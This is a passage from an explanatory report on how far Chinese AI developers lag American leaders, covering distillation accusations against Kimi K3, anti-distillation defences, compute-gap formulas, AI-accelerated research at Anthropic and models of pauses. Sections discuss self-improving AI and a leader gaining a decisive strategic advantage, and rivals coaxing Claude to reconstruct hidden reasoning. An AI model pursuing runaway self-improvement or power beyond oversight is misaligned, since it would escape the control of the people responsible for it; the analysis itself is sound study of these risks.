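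Sceptics doubted that Moonshot had enough time to train K3 on Fable's outputs. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May, before Fable had been available for long enough. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) dated Fable's release to 1 July, only 15 days before K3's preview. Fable was probably available earlier, because The Standard reported that the US government had forced its withdrawal about a month before K3's launch.

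A month would be enough to collect answers and fine-tune on them, since R1's final training took DeepSeek only about 80 hours. But it would be too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. So even if Kratsios is right, Moonshot must have built most of K3 before it could use Fable's outputs, though it may have used outputs from earlier Claude models. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips, probably for training. If it did, some of K3's quality came from compute rather than from Fable.

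### Kimi K3's weak cyber results

K3 did much worse at developing cyberattacks than its general benchmark scores suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents this as possible support for the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. A model that learned mainly from those answers would be strong at ordinary programming and weak at attacks, as K3 was.

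Other explanations fit about as well. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored lower than K3 on the same test (24% compared with 32%), so the weakness isn't unique to K3, the subject of Kratsios's accusation. Moonshot may not have trained K3 much for cyberattacks, and it reported no cyber benchmarks at launch. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which made the gap look larger than it would to ordinary customers. UK AISI and CAISI caution that K3's overall cyber rating came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and is less certain than the other ratings.

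K3's weakness now looks less like a lasting effect of distillation. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro, released less than four months after K3, more than doubled its score on the same benchmark, though Moonshot ran that test itself and the conditions may differ. If Claude's filters left a gap in K3's training, Moonshot seems to have filled it another way, perhaps through reinforcement learning on cyber tasks.

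### Countermeasures

The simplest defence is to hide the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. A rival then gets the answers without most of the reasoning behind them, although Anthropic says that both DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude to reconstruct its reasoning. Anthropic has also built systems to detect suspicious patterns of requests, tightened its checks on some types of account, and begun sharing information with other laboratories, cloud companies and governments. It is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. A leader could also withhold its best model from most customers, though it would lose sales.

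Researchers are studying how to show a model's reasoning to customers without teaching it to rivals. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) starts from the fact that a student model learns most from the tokens it finds hardest to predict. Many of these are self-talk, such as "hmm" or "wait", which tells a human reader little. Removing them leaves the explanation intact but disrupts the student's training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also proposes rewriting the reasoning before customers see it.

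The US government has so far relied mostly on diplomacy and threats. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats to draw attention to Chinese distillation, according to The Standard. The department argued in its cable that distilled models seem comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks but don't match their full performance. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist.

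None of these measures stops a company from distilling an open-weight model. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone distil it. Once one follower has reached a capability, others can acquire it from that follower's model without using the leader's product.

Anthropic gives no figures for how well its defences work, and the measured lags show no sign of an effect yet. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro was closer to the closed models at its release in November than K3 had been in July. Moonshot might have been closer still without the countermeasures, or it might have depended on Claude less than its accusers think.

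## Can a follower with less computing power keep up?

The leading American developers have roughly ten times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. If that ratio holds, a simple calculation suggests that a follower would be between 5 and 17 months behind, depending on how much it can borrow from the leader. After that, some researchers expect followers to catch up because extra compute brings less and less improvement, while others expect the leaders to pull away because they are buying so much more of it.

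### How large the gap is

A developer's total compute covers experiments, training and inference (running finished models for users). Training compute, the part that goes into making models, can be much smaller than the total. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI measures total compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. At the end of 2025 it put OpenAI at 1.7 million, Google DeepMind at 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, at 0.6 million. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's total could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

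Together these five had about 6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all of China had about 2.8 million in April 2026, for every use from chatbots to surveillance. One analyst counted chips and another independently counted workloads, and they got nearly the same answer. But the workload estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment. The analyst's own range of 10 to 30% would give 1.9 to 5.6 million, so the agreement may be luck. The same analyst estimated that only about 128,000 H100-equivalents were dedicated to training and research.

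*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) includes two broader comparisons: a Goldman Sachs projection of capital spending and an estimate of the training gap by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

| Comparison | Kind of compute | American side | Chinese side | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company spending on compute, 2025 | Total | Anthropic | MiniMax and Z.ai combined | Over 10 | Epoch AI |
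| Capital spending, 2026 | Total | Five cloud companies, $764 billion | Four technology companies, $102 billion | 7.5 | Heffernan |
| One data centre, November 2026 | Total | SpaceX's Colossus 2 | Huawei's Horinger | 14 | Epoch AI's *Our latest work* |
| Training compute, 2026 | Training | American developers | Chinese developers | About 16 | Heffernan |
| One reasoning model | Training | OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek's R1 | About 10 | Epoch AI |

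The capital-spending ratio probably understates the gap in compute, because Chinese companies can't freely buy the most efficient chips. The o1 figure is a guess. Still, tenfold is a reasonable rough estimate of the gap in both total and training compute.

### From a gap to a lag

Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor g every year and the follower always has 1/G as much. The follower now has what the leader had L years ago, where g^L = G. Taking logarithms,

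L = ln G / ln g

Training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, according to figures used in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025). At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute equals about 17 months of growth (ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years).

If both sides also use algorithms that improve threefold a year, effective compute grows by 5 × 3 = 15 times a year, and the lag falls to 10 months. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute, but the leader passed the follower's current level more recently. If distillation then lets the follower get about three times as much out of its compute, the gap in effective compute shrinks to about threefold and the lag to 5 months.

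| Case | Gap | Yearly growth | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 10-fold | 5-fold | 17 months |
| With shared algorithms | 10-fold | 15-fold | 10 months |
| With shared algorithms and distillation | 3-fold | 15-fold | 5 months |
| The Institute for Progress's gap, shared algorithms | 16-fold | 15-fold | 12 months |

The calculation treats capability as depending only on effective compute, which leaves out data and skill. It also makes three assumptions whose effect is easy to work out:

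- **The gap stays in proportion.** At 15-fold growth, each doubling of the gap adds about 3 months to the lag.
- **The follower gets new algorithms as soon as the leader does.** Getting them six months late would add about two and a half months.
- **Growth continues at the same rate.** If the leader's compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, which is how fast Epoch AI found that AI computing capacity had recently been growing, a tenfold gap with shared algorithms would mean 13 months rather than 10. A slowdown on both sides therefore lengthens the lag in months, even though the follower is no worse off relative to the leader.

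Most lags measured in 2026 were between 3 and 10 months, well short of 17, so followers can't have been relying on their own compute alone. The 5-month result falls within the observed range, but this is weak confirmation because the inputs are so uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, the same tenfold gap gives a lag of 7 months without distillation and about 3 with it.

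Heffernan reports a similar calculation by the Institute for Progress, in which a 16-fold gap in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, the actual lead is about 6.5, and distillation accounts for the difference. In the formula, halving the lag means taking the square root of the gap, so distillation would have to shrink it from 16-fold to 4-fold. That fits Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. But better engineering would also shorten the lag, as would chips that the estimate of China's compute had missed, so distillation may explain only part of the difference.

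### The case that followers converge

Training a model to a fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As the cost falls, more developers can afford a given capability, which the paper calls the access effect.

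They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements let everyone, including the leaders, do more with the money they already spend. They argue that leaders keep their advantage unless performance has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits, for example, reached 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost no room to improve.

The "meek models" argument of Gundlach and colleagues is that diminishing returns work like a ceiling even where there isn't an obvious one. It uses a scaling law for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

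loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective compute. More compute reduces the first term, but nothing reduces the 1.7. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year. The leader starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

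| Years from start | Leader's spending | Difference in loss | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

In this model, the difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader outspends the meek developer by an ever larger factor. But the lag in the last column grows by almost six months every year. The leader's later years bring so little improvement that the two developers' losses converge while the meek developer falls further behind in time.

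The result also depends on the leader and follower learning from the same kind of data. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that it holds once models learn by reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, since such models may acquire skills that human text doesn't contain. Their check against real models gave mixed results. The best models at a fixed price came much closer to the overall leader, but for models of a fixed size the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

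A second argument for convergence is that a shortage of compute makes followers inventive. The usual examples are DeepSeek's compressed memory and its less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says a company short of compute may also take more risks with unproven algorithms, because it loses less from a failed run than a company training at many times the scale would. Yet the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. Epoch AI thinks companies with more compute are, if anything, likely to innovate faster.

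### Convergence on which measure?

Several of the researchers behind the meek models argument later qualified it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that a leader's advantage eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. They call such measures "meek". On most measures without an upper limit the advantage persists, and they call these "mighty". (An unbounded measure can also be meek, but only if it grows extraordinarily slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.)

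The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Take a task in which a model has to get every step right. If it fails at each step with probability ε, the longest task it can finish half the time has

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε steps.

Suppose the follower fails on 1% of steps and the leader on 0.5%. Half the time, the follower can finish a task of 69 steps and the leader one of 138. Some years later, the follower fails on 0.1% of steps and the leader on 0.01%. The gap between their failure rates has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.09 percentage points, but the follower can now manage 693 steps and the leader 6,931.

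The right measure depends on what the model is for. A customer who checks an assistant's work every few minutes would hardly notice the leader's advantage by then, but it would matter a great deal to one who wants to leave the assistant alone for a month. Fogelson and colleagues compare this to chess. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a stronger program, even though that program would still beat the phone.

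The proofs concern the long run. On the meek measures, the gap grows before it shrinks, and Fogelson and colleagues accept that it could keep growing for a long time. So the theory allows for leaders pulling away over the next few years, even on tests where followers will eventually catch up.

### Why the gap might widen

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later tightened the rules. Chinese companies can respond by using domestic chips, buying weaker or smuggled foreign ones, or renting foreign chips through the cloud.

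Domestic production is limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two ratios implies that Huawei's overall disadvantage in computing power would only about halve.

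Huawei's chips are also harder to train on. Its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, is slightly worse for training than the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them. Counting all of China's chips therefore overstates how much computing power China can use to train a frontier model.

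China's computing power depends partly on the rules on foreign chips. In January 2026 Washington began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that Nvidia hadn't shipped any. American rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware mostly for operations abroad.

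Renting computing power is easier. The Institute for Progress estimated that remote access gave China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and would give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It expected China's total to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, with about 65% of the 2027 capacity on American-designed chips. The 4.6 million is far above ChinaTalk's April figure, partly perhaps because of growth, but also because such totals are uncertain.

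Even on that forecast, China's compute would grow about 1.9-fold in a year, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If the leading American companies' compute kept quadrupling annually and Chinese developers' compute grew only as fast as their country's total, each year the compute gap would double and the lag would lengthen by about 3 months. Chinese developers could slow this by taking a larger share of the country's chips, and American developers' compute can't grow faster than the world's chip supply indefinitely.

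Individual data centres show the gap between the two sides. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The main constraint is chips rather than electricity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones, so a site using Chinese chips would get only about 40% as much computing from the same power supply.

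The leaders can also raise more money. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The largest laboratories are planning projects that cost far more than their profits, but Epoch AI thinks a lack of financing is unlikely to stop them soon (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026).

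Experiments also require more compute as training runs grow, because small experiments can give misleading results about large runs. A follower with a tenth of the compute has to either run a tenth as many large experiments or rely on small, less informative ones.

Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". He has an interest in getting more compute for his company, but he also has a reason not to tell investors and customers that it is falling behind.

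### The record since DeepSeek-R1

Since January 2025 the lag has neither clearly shrunk nor clearly grown. The formula predicts this if the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap hadn't changed much, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. The lag would also have held steady if the compute gap had doubled and better distillation had cancelled the effect. Doubling the compute gap adds only about 3 months to the lag, which is less than the variation between different tests of the same model.

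Later estimates put Kimi K3 three to six months behind the frontier, although it had at first looked like proof that compute mattered less than people thought. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and cost 40% less. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models lagging, even while commentators described China as catching up.

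K3 is also a poor example of matching rivals with fewer resources. It has about four times as many parameters as R1 and wasn't sold at R1's steep discount. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) calls K3 "a near-frontier model priced like one". Running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, compared with $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Claude Fable 5, but only $640 for Grok 4.5. These prices don't show what training cost, so Moonshot may still have trained K3 efficiently. But the model's size suggests that Moonshot relied on scale as well as efficiency, and if the American accusation about restricted chips is true, the company had more compute than the export rules were meant to allow.

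Raschka's index shows no widening of the gap up to K3.1 Pro's release in November 2026. This is weak evidence about the next few years, because much of the compute that American companies are now paying for will first affect models they haven't released yet.

### Running the model once it exists

A follower that matches a leader's model still needs chips to serve it. Within days of K3's release, demand exceeded Moonshot's capacity, and the company temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared. It produced 33 tokens a second, while Fable 5 produced 73 and Sol produced 69.

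Open weights shift some of this burden to cloud companies and customers, who need a lot of hardware to run a model of K3's size. Even at four bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would require 18 H100s.

Inference also competes with research for the same chips. A leader can serve a large number of customers and still have a million H100-equivalents left for its next model. A follower with a tenth as much compute may have to choose, after a popular release, between serving its new customers and training the model it needs to keep up.

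## Would secrecy or AI-run research let a leader pull away?

Secrecy alone probably wouldn't let a leader pull away. Leaders now hide more than they did in 2023, but this seems to delay followers by months rather than years. AI-run research is the more serious possibility, because the leader's newest model does the research, and a follower can't get that model by reading about it. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, apparently mostly because of AI. Rivals' measured lags did not grow over that year, but those measurements leave out unreleased models, where the speed-up is clearest.

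### What leaders withhold

OpenAI stopped describing its methods when it released GPT-4, and it later hid the raw reasoning of o1. Google and Anthropic at first let users read their models' full chains of thought. In May 2025, Google switched to showing summaries, and Anthropic began summarising the longer chains of thought.

By 2026 leaders were also withholding whole models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers. Some of the pressure to restrict access came from the US government. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after an export control order of 12 June 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. An executive order that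 month also invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

Withholding a function deprives rivals of less than withholding a model does. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifts some safeguards for Mythos. When it sells Fable widely and restricts Mythos, a rival can't collect the answers that Fable's safeguards block but can still collect the rest.

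Rivals gain nothing from a model that its developer keeps in-house. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models that METR knew only by codename. They finished training in July, August–September and September–October, and none was public when METR published its findings on 5 November.

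Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that explaining the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

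### Public lags and private ones

Most published lags run from one public release to another. If each side waits for a while between finishing a model and releasing it, then

true lag = public lag + leader's wait − follower's wait.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 three months before releasing it, and Moonshot had held its model for one month, the true lag would be about four months rather than two. These waits are hypothetical, but OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached their scores earlier with private models.

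The lag between public releases may misstate the true gap, but its trend will be right if neither leaders nor followers change how long they wait before releasing a model. If leaders start to wait longer, the public lag shrinks even though no follower has improved. A leader that stopped releasing models would appear to lose its lead within months. The fairly steady public lags since early 2025 are therefore weak evidence that the true gap has held steady.

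Followers also lose the chance to train on the leader's outputs. By a rough calculation, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall about five months further behind if it lost all access. A delayed release should set a follower back by no more than the length of the delay, since it can start collecting the model's answers once the model is out.

### Announcing a result still reveals the direction

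People who doubt that secrecy would let a leader pull away usually argue that announcing a result already gives rivals much of what they need. OpenAI hid how it trained o1, but DeepSeek still passed o1-preview 130 days after its release.

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said jointly that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government but kept the methods and timelines to themselves. Other laboratories now know that such a search can succeed. The separate discoveries also suggest that neither company was far ahead of the other, though it is hard to be sure without dates.

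This reply depends on leaders having to announce their results. Until recently they mostly did, because a model earned money only when customers could use it. But a model that speeds up its developer's own research is valuable even if nobody outside hears of it.

Knowing the direction may also help followers less this time. METR's report confirmed that AI can greatly speed up AI research, which rivals had been expecting for years. They lack a model good enough to do it and the compute to run many copies.

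### An older argument about whether advances stay local

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly, a process he called "FOOM", because each improvement would make it better at designing the next. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction died out if each neutron led to slightly less than one more and grew exponentially if it led to slightly more than one. The first project to cross such a threshold might leave everyone else behind before they could respond.

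Hanson accepted that AI could make the whole economy grow much faster, but doubted that one project would capture the gains. Farming and then industry had each sped up growth enormously, and in both cases the new methods spread to others. He expected progress in AI to come from many small improvements and a lot of accumulated knowledge, which no single team could produce, so a project that traded with others would beat one that worked alone. Yudkowsky replied that a few deep insights might matter more, and that AI systems with different designs might be unable to share what they had learned.

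Language models have so far developed more as Hanson expected. Progress has depended on huge amounts of data and computing power, several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, and models of different designs can learn from each other's text. But people have done most of the research so far, so this record doesn't test Yudkowsky's prediction about AI that improves itself.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, who compiled the table of great-power races, called a lead large enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". He argued that a project's chance of gaining one depends largely on whether the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, takes longer than the lag between the top two projects. If takeoff lasts days and the lag is months, the leader finishes before its rival begins, whereas several projects will probably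 go through a decades-long takeoff at the same time. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months or years could have either outcome.

### How a short lag can become a large lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in the 2019 essay *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a leader might not need a sudden takeoff to pull away. The leader's advantage depends on how much progress it makes during the lag, which in turn depends on how fast the field is moving.

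Suppose a follower is four months behind the leader. If ability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as able as the follower. If ability doubles every month, the same lag amounts to four doublings, and the leader is 16 times as able.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a scenario that shows the same effect. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, and research becomes ten times as productive along the way, so the second half of the scale takes about three months. By Gan's formula, a follower that stays exactly six months behind is 0.06 below the leader at the start and 0.71 below when the leader reaches 1.

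The weak point in Kokotajlo's argument is the assumption that the lag stays at four months while everything else accelerates. If the follower's research also speeds up, catching up might still take one doubling's worth of work, which would be one month when ability doubles monthly. How much the lag shrinks probably depends on what the follower is waiting for. AI can write code and analyse experiments faster, but it does less to speed up chip delivery or data centre construction, and a large training run still takes weeks or months.

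### Evidence that AI is speeding up the leaders

METR had access to Anthropic's internal scores, training records and staff. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates vary a good deal:

| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Size |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5-fold |
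| Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7-fold |
| METR, using Anthropic's index and unreleased models | 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1- to 2.9-fold |
| METR, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4-fold |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2-fold (1.3 to 3) |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so real progress may have been slower. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

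Anthropic's own September estimate did not establish a doubling, but METR's report brings the figure close to that. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

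Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI carries out. In August 2026 Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no task that Claude did entirely by itself. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and that one copy of Claude studied how staff did them while another graded how automated they were. Those grades may be wrong.

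The 26% share of tasks also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If those tasks took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. So if Anthropic's pace has doubled, most of the gain must come from work in which Claude helps people rather than leads. Staff likewise told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance. In informal polls, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, partly because a person who works faster may still have to wait for experiments.

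There is less evidence for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very-high-effort pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This fourfold rise comes from only one codebase. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. If both companies are speeding up, they may pull away from followers but not from each other.

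#### Why the measured lag hasn't grown

Suppose a follower was four months behind Anthropic in October 2025 and kept to the old pace while Anthropic moved 1.9 times as fast. A year later, the follower would be where Anthropic would have been after eight months at the old pace. At the faster pace, Anthropic would have reached that point in 8 / 1.9, or 4.2, months, so the lag would have grown to 12 − 4.2, or 7.8, months. But on Raschka's index, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026.

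Followers may have sped up too, by distilling the leaders' models or using AI in their own research. Or most of Anthropic's acceleration may be in models the public hasn't seen. The commentator thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but that this explanation is hard to maintain once the internal models are included.

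METR's 1.4-fold estimate is inconclusive. It could mean that other laboratories have accelerated less than Anthropic, or that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was slower than the frontier's.

#### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

Each improvement in AI software makes research faster, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. Suppose each doubling in software quality takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, the next one takes 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, the next three take 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months. If each doubling instead makes research only 1.25 times as fast, the second and third take 4.8 and 5.8 months, and progress slows.

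In the accelerating case, the leader completes nearly five doublings in its first year. A follower four months behind on the same path has completed about two and a half by then, so the leader is ahead by a factor of more than five.

Nobody has measured these rates well. In November 2025 Epoch AI said the debate rested on shakier data and assumptions than most people realised, and called for experiments. Phil Trammell, also writing for Epoch AI, argues that even millions of virtual researchers might be limited by how well they can divide their work and combine the results. If so, a leader with ten times as many AI researchers would move less than ten times as fast. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but has little confidence in this finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

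In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains from AI-run research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It expected that to change within a few years, and thought the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. METR's report suggests the change came sooner.

### Followers have AI agents too

A follower can use AI to copy published work. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests how well AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code and running the experiments without seeing the original code. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21% of the available marks. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

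A benchmark from researchers at Meta comes closer to testing what a follower does. Agents had to reproduce a series of known speedups in training a small language model. They often failed, even with hints as detailed as pseudocode.

Agents do much better when they have a paper's original code. On CORE-Bench, where agents run that code to reproduce the paper's results, the best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks in 2024. By the end of 2025, the benchmark's developers considered it solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 95%.

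These results all come from models at least a year old, and current agents would presumably do better. But leaders now publish few papers on their main methods and even less code, while followers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still describe much of what they do. Agents are therefore likely to help followers copy each other more than they help them copy the leaders.

Agents could also reduce the value of secrecy. A follower that knows only the direction has to test several possible methods, and agents can write the code for all of them at once. The follower still needs compute to run the experiments, and the leader has more of it. The follower may also have to work with weaker agents if the leader keeps its best ones to itself.

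### What happens if the leader stops

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the leading laboratories to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. A common objection to a pause is that rivals would soon catch up, and Gan's model estimates how long that would take.

In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which covers everything it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. In the simplest version,

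follower's speed = a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap and δ is the share that diffusion closes. As the follower approaches a leader that has stopped, there is less left to learn and its progress slows. It catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG / a.

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. A follower that had kept pace with the leader before the pause would need (5 × ln 5) / 4, or about 2, times its original lag to catch up, so one that was six months behind would take about 12 months.

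Gan took both the 12 months and the six-month lag as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then solved for the diffusion rate that would make them consistent. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. This share is very sensitive to the assumed lag. In the simple version, with the 12 months unchanged, a four-month lag raises the share to 94% and an eight-month lag lowers it to 58%.

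The model's follower also seems weaker than the real ones. It does its own research at the pace the leader could manage with 1.7% of its compute, whereas leading Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the leader's compute. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so a tenth of the compute gives about 0.32 of the leader's pace. In the model, a follower at 0.27 of the leader's pace catches up in 9.1 months, and one at 0.42 catches up in 7.6 months. If Gan is right about everything else, a pausing leader would probably have eight or nine months rather than 12.

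A leader could instead slow down without stopping. The leader in Gan's analysis could cut the share of its compute that goes to capability research from half to just under 1% and still stay ahead. By the same formula, the minimum would be about 5% against a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. At the minimum, the lead gradually shrinks to almost nothing, so the leader would have little time to respond if the follower surprised it.

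Secrecy would help a pausing leader somewhat. Halving the rate of diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, for instance by restricting its access to chips, extends it to 13.5.

A pause that both sides keep would preserve the gap, but the longer it lasted, the less time the leader would have to react if the follower broke the agreement. Gan assumes that both sides double their compute every six months during the pause. A follower that secretly restarted its research on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it restarted after a year, and 5.7 months if it restarted after two.

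## How well do past lags predict the next one?

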